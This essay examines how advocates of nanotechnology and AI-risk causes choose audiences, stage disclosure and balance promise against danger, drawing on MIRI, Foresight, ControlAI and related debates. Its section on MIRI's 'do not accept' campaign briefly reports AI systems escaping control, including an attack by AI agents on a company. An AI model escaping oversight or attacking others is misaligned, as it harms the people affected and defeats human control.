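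Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment's study of ten research fields that each aimed to develop a technology provides a little more evidence. They recorded which of 29 possible advantages each field had in each year, and judged that eight fields had become self-sustaining, meaning that they no longer depended on a small group of people or funders. All eight had early prototypes and freedom from attack by mainstream scientists when they became established. The other two, atomically precise manufacturing (another name for Drexler's proposal) and a programme to reverse ageing, had neither.

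This can't show whether the attacks held the fields back, because scientists tend to attack fields that have no prototype. Snodin also cautioned that he and Kinniment probably picked these two because people in their own circles talked about them. Still, a complete lack of money, which is a common excuse, was not the problem. Both fields had received at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) for a decade or more from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. Fame wasn't necessary either, since several of the successful fields became established without a prestigious advocate or much public awareness.

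Two of the successes suggest that it may matter whether results come before publicity. DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, is about the closest existing relative of molecular manufacturing. It grew because one persistent scientist produced good results from the 1980s onwards, until there was enough for others to join in. Cultured meat did benefit from publicity. It became self-sustaining in 2013, the year when Mark Post served a laboratory-grown hamburger at a televised tasting, but by then about 30 laboratories were working on it and it had a product to show. Drexler published a technical paper five years before his popular book, but his full technical treatment came six years after it. At most, these cases support the view that publicity is risky for a would-be research field while it has little to show. They don't show that Drexler would have got his nanofactory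 if he had sought less publicity.

### AI: from a movement to research

Muehlhauser had faced a version of this choice as executive director of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, when it shifted from building a movement to doing research.

In its first years the institute appealed directly to anyone interested in AI. Muehlhauser later said this had attracted people who liked future technology rather than people who were good at thinking, and that their reactions to basic arguments about AI were more or less random. Yudkowsky therefore wrote a long series of essays and a Harry Potter novel to promote clear reasoning, and introduced the readers they attracted to the subject of AI. The institute also supported LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, and from 2006 ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

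Some sympathisers thought that this was driving away the specialists. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that when a speaker has low credibility, listeners who find one claim absurd turn against the whole subject and avoid it so that nobody will associate them with it. The student reported that most of his or her clever acquaintances who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The main example was Yudkowsky's remark about who would see the planet to safety if a meteorite hit him. The student wrote that even if Yudkowsky's work was that important, outsiders could not check this.

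The student concluded that giving money to the institute probably made extinction more likely, and urged donors to wait until its staff were more careful. Carl Shulman, who worked on the same risks, thought the institute's overall effect on the cause was still positive. Neither view was based on a count of people. In February 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. The note described the concerns as legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and said they no longer applied to MIRI.

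By then the institute had changed course. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser announced the sale of the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, under the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He presented movement-building as a completed stage. After twelve years spent mostly on it, he explained, the institute had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. Most of the proceeds from the sale went into a fund for a research team. The institute also agreed to give up its name so that people would not confuse it with the buyer, and MIRI (2013) announced its new name in January.

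In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong discussion from 2013, a reader argued that MIRI's top priority should be a short, plain document to convince the public that AI could be dangerous. The reader said a good explanation could reach a million people, whereas proving another theorem would add only that theorem. Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but not for MIRI, because its ideas are too far from what people already believe. He guessed that 1,000 pamphlets about wells might move five people to useful action, and that it would take 100,000 pamphlets about AI to do the same. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which achieved nothing.

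The reader made the fair point that one failed pamphlet is weak evidence against pamphlets in general, and said that an hour's conversation had been enough to make intelligent people take the danger seriously. An AGI researcher in the same discussion complained instead that many of the people who might build a dangerous AI were following the debate and were still unconvinced. The researcher wanted MIRI to give them a technical argument before it made a video for anyone else.

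### What machine-learning researchers would read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a small pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns. They randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences and showed them eight short essays and talks about AI risk. About 28 researchers went through all eight and rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

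The researchers most liked a set of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher. They least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra also did poorly. Gates and Burns admired both the talk and the essay, as did many people already worried about AI. The researchers said they wanted to hear from people in their own field and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction.

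The study gives advocates less guidance than it seems to. Gates and Burns measured whether researchers enjoyed and agreed with a text, but not whether it changed their minds about extinction. One commenter noted that the two unpopular pieces may also have been the most direct about that danger. If so, the ratings might only show that people prefer a less demanding message. The researchers also all received the pieces in the same order, so an early piece could have affected reactions to a later one. In addition, Gates gave the talk that ranked second.

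Talking with researchers may influence them more than giving them something to read. Earlier in 2022 Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field, and in a follow-up five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The follow-up had no comparison group, and a lasting effect on researchers' beliefs doesn't necessarily change what they work on.

### From elite institutions to online creators

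While MIRI did research, wealthy technology donors funded efforts to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants for this purpose in the decade before 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. People trained or supported with this money went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

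In 2020 MIRI conceded that the research programme it had started three years earlier had mostly failed. In 2023 it gave policy and communications priority over research, a change it explained publicly in 2024. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's latest models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuading people. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in AI, had spoken publicly about the danger, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

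MIRI still thought its policy work would very probably fail, but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. One staff member disagreed and argued that the field mainly lacked strong technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies.

By the spring of 2026, other groups were trying to reach the public through online video. The Inquirer described a gathering in Berkeley for creators who had just finished an eight-week fellowship on AI. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, said there was now plenty of research on how AI could escape human control but too few people to explain it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap" and noted that many people now get their information from creators, whose sponsored videos had reached far more viewers than his group's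 own. Advocates also saw an opportunity in growing anger at AI companies on both the left and the right.

Critics of the elite strategy also saw ties to AI companies and the influence of money as reasons to change it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit focused on AI fairness and accountability, blamed money on both sides for polarising policymakers into either embracing or rejecting AI safety.

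The advocates were seeking a mass audience while most of the relevant scientists disagreed with them. The Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and thought the forecasts overestimated existing technology and underestimated the complexity of the real world. The criticism about existing technology has not held up well. The advocates' approach resembled the mistake that Muehlhauser had described, but their situation was different. AI safety already had its own researchers and money, and the support of some famous scientists, so a hostile profession could not deprive it of people and funding as cryobiologists had done to cryonics. Its aims also differed, because Muehlhauser and Snodin both studied how to grow a field, which requires scientists. A group that wants a ban needs a majority of legislators, and many of the specialists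 it would have to persuade are paid to build the technology it wants to ban.

The history of AI doesn't settle whether outreach should start with specialists. The movement began with popular appeals and grew anyway, which counts against Muehlhauser's lesson. But it had spent a decade on research and elite institutions before it turned to a mass audience, which is roughly what he would have advised. Much of its growth probably came from AI itself, since the release of ChatGPT did more for the subject than any pamphlet. Muehlhauser had found that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth comes from advocates and how much from outside events.

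### Signs of the wrong audience

Before spending any money, an advocate can ask what would happen if the whole audience agreed. If every reader of *Engines of Creation* had believed Drexler in 1986, they could have sent money, but a research programme also needed people who could test his chemistry and award research grants, and very few readers could do either.

Yudkowsky's early appeals attracted people who shared his enthusiasm for the future but could not reliably follow his argument. A group that gets a similar response may need to reach a different audience more than it needs to explain itself better.

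Once specialists reject work because of who did it, as the cryobiologists did in 1985, advocates cannot persuade them, at least for the time being. It is harder to tell whether specialists can be persuaded when they agree politely and carry on as before. If a researcher accepts that AI could kill everyone but keeps making it more powerful, the advocate should probably talk to whoever employs or regulates that researcher instead.

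Decision-makers can be the wrong audience even when they are friendly. Kokotajlo feared that advocates would end up being influenced by the people they meant to influence. This has begun to happen when an advocate drops proposals because a contact in government or industry would dislike them. With the public, the warning sign is that the audience keeps growing while its priorities stay the same and the experts closest to the subject become angrier.

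Advocates often don't notice when they are making excuses for failing to persuade people. According to the 2010 post, Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, seemed to believe that anyone put off by Yudkowsky's remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. Darwin decided that most cryobiologists did not want cryonics to work. Either man may have been right, but advocates who blame every refusal on the listener will never find out that they are talking to the wrong people.

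## Deciding how much to say at first

An advocate who has chosen an audience still has to decide how much to tell it at first. If the advocate says all at once that machines may outthink humanity, take the Solar System apart and perhaps kill everyone, people may stop listening before they hear the argument. But if the advocate saves the strangest parts for later, people may feel tricked when they discover them.

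Yudkowsky worked out a method for deciding how much to say at first in *The Plan to Singularity*, when he wanted to build a superhuman AI before anyone developed nanotechnology. He later gave up that goal, but the method would work equally well for a campaign to build AI or to stop it.

### Shock levels

Yudkowsky started from how much strangeness an audience can accept. In 1999 he published a scale of shock levels from 0 to 4. A person's level is set by the most radical technology they are comfortable with, though they may have heard of much more radical ones.

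| Shock level | Technologies a person can consider calmly | Typical people | Highest level for a first document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | The general public, most politicians and journalists | 2 |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Programmers, early adopters | 3 |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans | 4 |
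| 3 | Molecular manufacturing, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer | Transhumanists, who want technology to transform human beings | 4 |
| 4 | Superintelligence and the end of life as we know it | People trying to bring it about | 4 |

The last column follows from his general rule of avoiding jumps of more than two levels. A science fiction fan could read a concrete description of superintelligence, but a programmer at level 1 should first read about nanotechnology and human-level AI. In an article for readers at levels 1 and 2, he would have said that nobody can predict what an enhanced mind would do, but left out the idea that each improvement in intelligence speeds up the next. He reasoned that shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. An introduction therefore needs enough shock to interest potential recruits, but more may be unwise.

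The rule doesn't work for the largest audience, the general public. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could say much about superintelligence below level 3, so he accepted that the public might have to jump three levels.

The Foresight Institute recommended the scale to its readers and suggested they find their own level by looking for the one where lower levels seem boring and higher ones "flaky". It added that careful wording could move people up the scale, and that it was not endorsing any level as correct. That last caution matters because, as a commenter in *Shock levels are point estimates*, a LessWrong discussion, explained, the scale measures comfort, and someone can be comfortable discussing the wildest scenario without believing that it will happen. An advocate who raises a listener from level 1 to level 3 has therefore made the listener more comfortable with the ideas, but the listener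 may still disagree with them.

Yudkowsky offered no test of the two-level rule. Events can also move a whole population up the scale without advocates' help. In 1999, human-level AI belonged on level 3, with mind-copying. By September 2026, company heads were telling reporters that human-level AI had arrived.

### Documents for newcomers, the curious and the committed

Journalists traditionally held that anyone who presented only part of an idea to make a better impression was lying. Yudkowsky thought this would have been hard to dispute in 1990. By 1999, though, even a printed article could include a web address, so it could lead readers to the rest of the idea instead of presenting it all. He planned different writing for each stage of their reading.

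Newcomers would meet the idea in a magazine article, a television interview or a web page that outside sites linked to. Readers interested or horrified enough to follow the link would reach websites written for the curious, which would contain far more future shock. Committed readers would go on to everything else. Yudkowsky (1998) had already written *Singularity Analysis* for this last group, and he opened it by regretting that it was only for people who knew the issues well enough to have taken a position. He admitted that he had not yet rewritten his own sites to fit the scheme.

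The newcomers' article had to be mild partly because readers would retell it to friends. A reader can follow a carefully built argument but cannot repeat all of it, so the article had to be harmless even when somebody retold only the highlights, in the wrong order. It also had to be short. *Memetics* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a summary of the method in the style of the Ten Commandments, tells writers to leave out "endless caveats" and put them on the web pages instead. That saves space, but the caveats are often what a newcomer most needs to judge a claim.

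To keep this honest, Yudkowsky proposed a rule he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer may leave out details and reduce the scale of what is described, but the logic and the emotions must stay the same when the reader learns the rest, so that the first article doesn't come to feel like a lie. Writers must also believe every statement they make, and appeal only to emotions they think fit to act on themselves.

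He illustrated the rule with his own expectation that superhuman AIs would rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. An article for newcomers could instead describe people with enhanced intelligence who help humanity by making scientific discoveries. The hopes and the moral argument would be much the same, but the article would break the rule, because he did not believe in that future and readers would eventually find out. He therefore advised writers to stay vague about the form superhuman help would take. Readers would then imagine whatever they could cope with, and when they learned more, they would blame their own imagination rather than the writer.

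### How many readers make one recruit

Yudkowsky wanted this trail to produce helpers. He estimated that for each recruit likely to help in the early stages, at least 1,000 people would have to read the article, not just buy the magazine. He thought an audience already at level 2 or 3 should do about ten times better, which implies about 100 readers per recruit.

An institute that needed 20 recruits would therefore have to reach at least 20,000 general readers, or about 2,000 from a preselected audience. If only one in ten of a magazine's buyers read the article, reaching 20,000 readers would require a circulation of 200,000.

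These figures rest on very little evidence. Yudkowsky derived the 1,000 from one of his own websites and gave no count of its readers or recruits. He claimed to know only the order of magnitude, so the true figure could easily be 300 or 3,000, and the 20 recruits could require from 6,000 to 60,000 readers. Visitors to his website had also chosen to read about such things, so they are a poor guide to the readers of a general magazine. The tenfold improvement was a guess, and he said he was not sure how the figure varied with shock level.

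Muehlhauser later guessed that 100,000 pamphlets might move five people, or one person per 20,000 pamphlets. The two guesses would agree if one pamphlet in twenty were read, but neither man based his guess on an actual count.

Even a rough estimate like this affects how people write. If one reader in 1,000 matters, the writer will choose material that attracts that reader without alarming the other 999. But a campaign for a new law needs support from many of the 999.

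### When leaving things out becomes concealment

The consistency rule protects only those who read on. Suppose 1,000 people read the newcomers' article and 50 follow the link. Those 50 can correct anything they wrongly imagined. The other 950 keep a milder picture of the future than the writer's own, and they never feel deceived because they never learn of the difference. The writer stayed vague expecting them to form that milder picture.

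A stricter test is whether the missing part would change what the reader does next. Staged disclosure becomes concealment when advocates ask for money, a signature or a vote before telling people something that could change their answer. Someone reading about AI on a train loses little if the article omits the fate of the Solar System. But if the article ends with an appeal for money, the reader would surely want to know that the institute hopes to bring about "the end of the human condition", as Yudkowsky put it elsewhere in the plan.

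Yudkowsky left things out partly for the reason a teacher does, because beginners would not understand them. But he also described the problem as one of telling the public about the approaching end of life as they knew it "without creating a lot of opposition". This second reason matters because the people most likely to object were the ones he had most reason to tell.

His wish to keep the subject out of politics raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. On the easiest and safest path he could imagine, politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the subject, and people hostile to technology would be worrying about something else. He would start preparing the general public only when it became necessary, or when the institute could withstand a public row. He thought superhuman AI should perhaps arrive without becoming a matter of public policy, if that was possible.

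He favored the quiet path because he saw the design of the AI's goals as an engineering problem, and expected that once people treated it as a political one, directors, governments and television commentators would all demand a say. He feared political control more than the mistakes engineers might make. He also doubted that the quiet path would last, because he expected somebody to spread the idea whatever he did. He published all of this on the web, so it was not secret, but few voters would have come across a long technical plan, even though its success would have changed their lives as much as the engineers'.

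The institute he founded now holds the opposite view. MIRI's *Take Action* describes the whole human race as the key stakeholders in superintelligence and says that "everyone has a right to weigh in".

Avoiding politics may also have had a practical drawback. According to *robo's Shortform* (robo, 2024), people worried about AI spent 2013 to 2023 trying to stop dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and thought it gauche to ask governments to make it illegal. They were then unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. The writer called this a lukewarm opinion "from the gut", but it fits MIRI's own history.

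### The full view or a moderate one

In 2024, as part of its move from research to "raising an alarm" (MIRI, 2025), MIRI decided to tell every audience its full view, including its prediction of extinction and its demand for a worldwide halt. Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager that the institute should stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics treats as acceptable, and protect its credibility by not seeming weird.

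There is a good case for their advice. Politicians work by making deals, and someone who asks for a worldwide halt has little to trade. A listener who finds one claim absurd may reject everything else the speaker says, as a critic of the institute warned in 2010. Moderate demands can also attract allies who care about other things. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, as well as ControlAI. The declaration, which readers can sign on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, opens with people losing their place as creators and caregivers, and then in most jobs. One item in its long list is a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

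MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring the advice. Many organisations were already taking the moderate approach, including people who privately agreed with MIRI but watered down their views in public, so nobody was stating the candid position. Audiences were also numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, MIRI thought that a moderate message could never motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings for a while, but expected to keep its reputation for honesty.

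Outsiders can't check what people say in private, and MIRI offered no evidence that audiences can detect manipulation. The third reason is stronger, because a legislator who backs safety tests to protect jobs has not agreed to a worldwide halt, and may feel used on learning that the campaigner always wanted one. Hiding that aim would break Yudkowsky's consistency rule. A campaigner who wants only the safety tests isn't hiding anything, so a moderate request is dishonest only when it conceals a larger aim.

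MIRI's practice is also less extreme than its slogan about "shattering" the Overton window. Its smaller request is that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch" so that they could halt AI development if they later chose to. It also planned a short popular book, with an online reference for the complexities that would not fit. MIRI still spreads its argument over several documents, much as Yudkowsky had proposed, but it no longer saves the conclusion for later.

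Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong) gave their book a very blunt title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an anniversary post named after it, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recalled that the book was an instant bestseller in September 2025 and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress the following January. Its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. The blunt message did not shut MIRI out of public life, though its advisers had feared it would. It is harder to say whether a milder book would have done better, or how many readers this one persuaded.

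Candid speakers say what they believe, but they may believe it too confidently. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's strategy, a commenter defended confident predictions by pointing out that an outcome can be more certain than the path to it. For example, nobody can tell when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. The logic is sound, but the prediction about the atom relies on many measurements of half-lives, and nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. A candid advocate should tell newcomers about that difference.

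### Telling people when it may matter

A first message, whether blunt or mild, can leave out when the technology might arrive. In *Thoughts on getting the attention of ordinary people for far-out ideas*, notes for a gathering of Foresight's supporters, McCluskey (1999) argued that Foresight had put great effort into showing that a nanotechnology revolution was possible, but that this was "only half the battle". Ordinary people compare the predicted change with past ones, conclude that it will take about a century, and feel no need to learn more. McCluskey had reacted the same way to *Engines of Creation* and took about ten years to seriously doubt that conclusion. The main reason was hearing intelligent people mention Zyvex, the company that hoped to build an assembler, without treating it as a joke.

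He did not want advocates to name a year. He thought they only needed to convince people that they could not safely rule out a revolution within 20 years, and that it hardly mattered whether the chance was 50% or 99%. He also thought people would not believe claims that sounded incredible, so he wanted advocates to talk less about revolution and more about familiar trends, such as steadily improving computer chips, and realistic steps towards an assembler.

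The 20 years ended in 2019 without a nanofactory. A 99% chance now looks far too high, but McCluskey hasn't been proven wrong, since he had claimed only that the danger was worth taking seriously. Advocates risk their credibility when they give a time frame instead of saying only that something is possible. But without a time frame, a listener can accept the whole argument and still reasonably leave the problem to later generations.

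### The "do not accept" campaign

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a partner called Don't Panic. It presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that companies have accepted on the public's behalf. The campaign includes a short film, which MIRI reportedly intended to show in cinemas, and a website, *Do not accept*, where people can watch the film, read the "terms" and sign a petition.

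rcc (2026) writes in *rcc's Shortform*, a critical post on LessWrong, that the film tells viewers artificial superintelligence threatens everything they love but doesn't explain what it is or why it would be a threat. A newcomer who saw only the film would learn that somebody thinks a technology with an unfamiliar name could end humanity, and that there is a website to visit.

The critic thought some viewers would confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for ordinary AI. The critic also compared the film to an advertisement that claims scientists are trying to kill you and then gives a web address, which few people would visit just to hear the argument.

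Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that AI might wipe out humanity. He found the word "superintelligence" fairly self-explanatory. He said there were already plenty of intellectual introductions, and that many people respond better to an emotional appeal followed by an explanation.

The critic agreed about emotion but thought this film attached it to the wrong thing. The film makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already knew, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. Most people, rcc argued, think of AI as bad customer-service chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, so *The Terminator* seems very remote.

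Both of them were guessing about people unlike themselves. A little evidence supports Biddulph. In September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying publicly that almost everyone at the leading companies saw a decent chance of AI killing us all by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, reported that people who seldom discussed AI were suddenly asking him whether it would kill us all. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, does not believe it will, but his experience suggests that some viewers would already have heard AI linked to human extinction. Seth Herd, another commenter, argued that even a purely emotional advertisement would remind such people of the problem, and that having no advertisements suggests hardly anyone cares. But a reminder does not help people who have never heard the argument, and a cinema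 audience will include many of them.

The website gives them more. Its five terms, written as if by the companies, say that AIs are already escaping control, nobody understands how they work, companies keep breaking their safety promises, "this will very likely kill everyone", and the companies can't stop because someone else might build it first. The first term has strong evidence behind it, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. But none of the terms mentions superintelligence, so a newcomer could easily think "this" means the chatbots already on sale.

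The claim about killing everyone also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's consistency rule. MIRI does believe it, but the statement displayed beneath it, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, says only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A reader who went on to *The Problem*, MIRI's half-hour introduction (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), would find Hinton suggesting a 10% chance within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another, neither of which means "very likely".

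*The Problem* also contains the link the critic missed. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence would very probably pursue goals of its own, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, which would make it lethal. A short film would have room for two sentences of this argument.

Signers of the petition tell AI companies that they "do not accept these terms". MIRI asks visitors to its main website to demand an international pause from their representatives, and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same. Someone could sign the petition out of anger at broken promises without wanting a pause, so MIRI can't count every signature as support for one.

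## Weighing benefits against risks in the message

Once advocates know how much they want to reveal, they have to decide how to balance the technology's benefits against its risks. Some lead with the benefits, some give both equal space, and some lead with the risks. A few deliberately respond to the warnings by describing a future people would want.

Suppose a group wants a law requiring government inspectors to test the most powerful AI systems before companies can release them. It could write the same short appeal in four ways.

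| Mix | The appeal |
|---|---|
| Promise first | AI could soon cure diseases that have defeated doctors for centuries. Inspectors would help us get there safely. Write to your legislator today. |
| Promise and danger together | An AI that can design a cure can also design a plague, because both take the same skill. Inspectors would help us get the cure without the plague. Write to your legislator today. |
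| Danger first | Companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control, and leading scientists say it could kill everyone. No inspector has the power to stop them. Write to your legislator today. |
| Hopeful future | It is 2050, and children learn about cancer in history lessons. We got here because people decided early what they wanted from AI and sent inspectors to hold the companies to it. Write to your legislator today. |

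The request is the same in every version, but the reason for it changes. Someone who reads only the first version might sensibly oppose the inspectors, because they could delay the cures. The second explains why anyone would want inspectors for a useful technology, but the reader has to believe in both a cure and a plague. A reader of the third may wonder why the group doesn't ask for a ban. The fourth offers hope but hardly mentions what could go wrong.

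### Promise first

Christine Peterson put the benefits of nanotechnology first in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), a newsletter for supporters. She expected more than 10,000 species a year to die out in the 1990s, and proposed a "BioArchive Project" to freeze tissue from as many as possible. Future nanotechnology would restore the species from their DNA. The sampling could be crude, such as a helicopter dragging a rake through the rainforest canopy, because later machines would sort out the cells.

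Peterson was open about what Foresight stood to gain. The project would "make clear the lifesaving potential of nanotechnology" and build an alliance with environmental groups, which had political power. She hoped that people who already cared about wildlife would come to see nanotechnology as helping their cause. Drexler still favoured this emphasis in 1992, because he feared an arms race.

An obvious way for outreach to fail is through hype. The Foresight Institute now says that scientists who could not yet see how to build medical miracle machines did not want people to expect such machines from them. Chemists would have had to deliver what Drexler and Peterson had promised.

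Promising a future rescue can also make people less careful now. Peterson foresaw the objection that frozen samples would weaken the urge to protect habitats. She asked what future generations would think of people who had a workable plan and still let so many species die out. She also argued that people would relax only to the extent that they were sure the plan would work. But people can become sure of a plan because they have read a hopeful article about it, and the machines this plan relied on in 1988 still don't exist.

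### Promise and danger together

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), addressed benefits and risks in the same paragraph of their home page, *Nanotechnology Research* (printed November 2007). They wrote that molecular manufacturing would radically transform the world, but that nobody knew whether the change would be beneficial or "horrendously destructive".

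CRN presented the benefits and risks together because both came from a nanofactory's ability to copy itself quickly, which lets it make medical robots as fast as weapons. CRN therefore opposed both leaving the technology unmanaged and giving it up. Treder and Phoenix told Cascio that they wanted rapid development "not because we believe it is safe, but because we believe it is risky". By responsible development they meant preventing an arms race and a monopoly, sharing the benefits widely, regulating environmental effects worldwide, and guarding against economic collapse.

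They also warned that unnecessary restrictions could let millions of people die for lack of products that a nanofactory could make. They therefore rejected what they called the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might pose a risk, because it does not account for the risks of doing nothing. They accepted an "active" form, under which people should find the least risky realistic plan and take responsibility for the remaining risk.

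In IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, Treder compared society to a driver heading for a distant chasm at night. Instead of turning back, the driver phones someone with a satellite view, who may be able to get a bridge built in time. CRN's 2003 announcement, *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers*, presented 11 risks along with proposed solutions, and Phoenix stressed that the findings were preliminary.

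Treder and Phoenix expected this mix to make people take the dangers seriously without turning against the technology, but it gave convinced readers little to do. CRN wanted "wise, comprehensive, and balanced plans", and its home page invited visitors to join a network, subscribe to a newsletter or donate. Keeping the message general was honest, since Treder and Phoenix did not think there were simple solutions. However, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), a review of persuasion research, reports that across 18 studies, messages with a specific recommendation were somewhat more persuasive than messages with a general one.

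Presenting both benefits and risks also did not address doubts about whether molecular manufacturing would work. Both depend on a working nanofactory, and CRN told visitors that the next industrial revolution was "right around the corner". A message can weigh a technology's benefits and risks fairly and still exaggerate the likelihood that it will arrive.

### Danger first

ControlAI raises the risk of human extinction in the first paragraph of *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The plan is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then to inform every relevant person in the democratic process. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI says this doesn't take sophisticated persuasion and advises, "Just tell the truth!" It reports that most of the lawmakers and journalists it reaches have never heard the problem explained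 plainly, and that one honest conversation is often enough to persuade someone. That is encouraging, though people who agree to a meeting about extinction may be easier to convince than others.

MIRI also leads with the danger, because it doubts that a milder message could win a worldwide shutdown. This approach requires care, since one exaggerated claim could discredit the rest. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, a new member of MIRI's communications staff writes that "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not", and gives the need to protect credibility as the best explanation for the institute's disappointing output over the previous six months.

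Many listeners don't believe the warning. Wilson wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that, when he talked with friends and family, he found it hard to make the danger sound like anything but far-fetched science fiction. They told him that every new technology brings predictions of catastrophe and that the catastrophe never comes. Others may accept some danger but care more about something else. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) looked at the 26% of people who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 59% who agreed. The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change.

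People who do believe the warning may become fatalistic. The most useful evidence comes from 30 meta-analyses of experiments that each compared two versions of a message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) brings them together and expresses each difference as a correlation, where zero means the two versions were equally persuasive. Making a threat look more severe had an average correlation of 0.12. Showing that the recommended action would work averaged 0.20, as did showing people that they could take it. The gaps are modest and the results varied a lot between studies, but they suggest that a frightening message needs a remedy people believe in.

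ControlAI seems to have thought of this. In *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, it tells readers that "a great future for humanity is possible" and offers an action that takes less than two minutes. This addresses whether readers can act, but not whether acting will help. A driver who puts on a seat belt is immediately safer, whereas someone who writes to a legislator has to hope that thousands of others will do the same and that rival governments will then agree on a ban.

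Panic could lead governments to adopt policies that make things worse. CRN feared that they would outlaw private nanofactories without being able to prevent them, so that society would lose many of the benefits while criminals still had the technology.

### Hopeful futures as a counterweight

Foresight's Existential Hope programme responds to the complaint that people concerned with the future talk mostly about threats. "We cannot create what we cannot imagine," the institute wrote when announcing its 2023 Existential Hope Day. Participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed how AI might improve learning and help resolve conflicts, and how people might live beyond Earth. In their report on the day, *Existential Hope Day 2023*, Duettmann and Erkers (2023) wanted a balanced approach that recognised both risks and opportunities.

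The programme now supports fellows each year and runs a podcast, *Existential Hope*, on which guests describe the future they would like. One guest, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, discussed why the safest AI might be one that doesn't know what people want. In April 2025 Foresight and the Future of Life Institute launched a free online course, which Foresight introduced on the podcast. Participants work out their own picture of a good future with AI, including how people would govern it and earn a living. In the 1988 newsletter, by contrast, Peterson told readers what nanotechnology would do for them.

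Hope of this kind may help a listener who has heard the warnings and given up. But it can balance the warnings only for people who have already heard them, and for anyone else it is another promise. The claim that hopes get too little attention also fits Foresight's own circles better than a television audience. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs.

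People may not need to imagine a better future to protect themselves. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer to avoid a disaster, without needing an inspiring picture of the future. A shared picture is more useful when people have to choose between several possible futures, as they would if they managed to control superintelligence.

### One-sided and two-sided messages

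A message that mentions both promise and danger may still be what persuasion researchers call one-sided. A one-sided message gives only arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. The cure and the plague in the invented appeal are both reasons to have inspectors, so that version is one-sided too. It would become two-sided if the group added, "Some engineers say inspections would delay new medicines." Researchers call this a nonrefutational message because it leaves the objection unanswered. It would become refutational if the group went on, "But an inspection would take weeks, and testing a medicine takes years."

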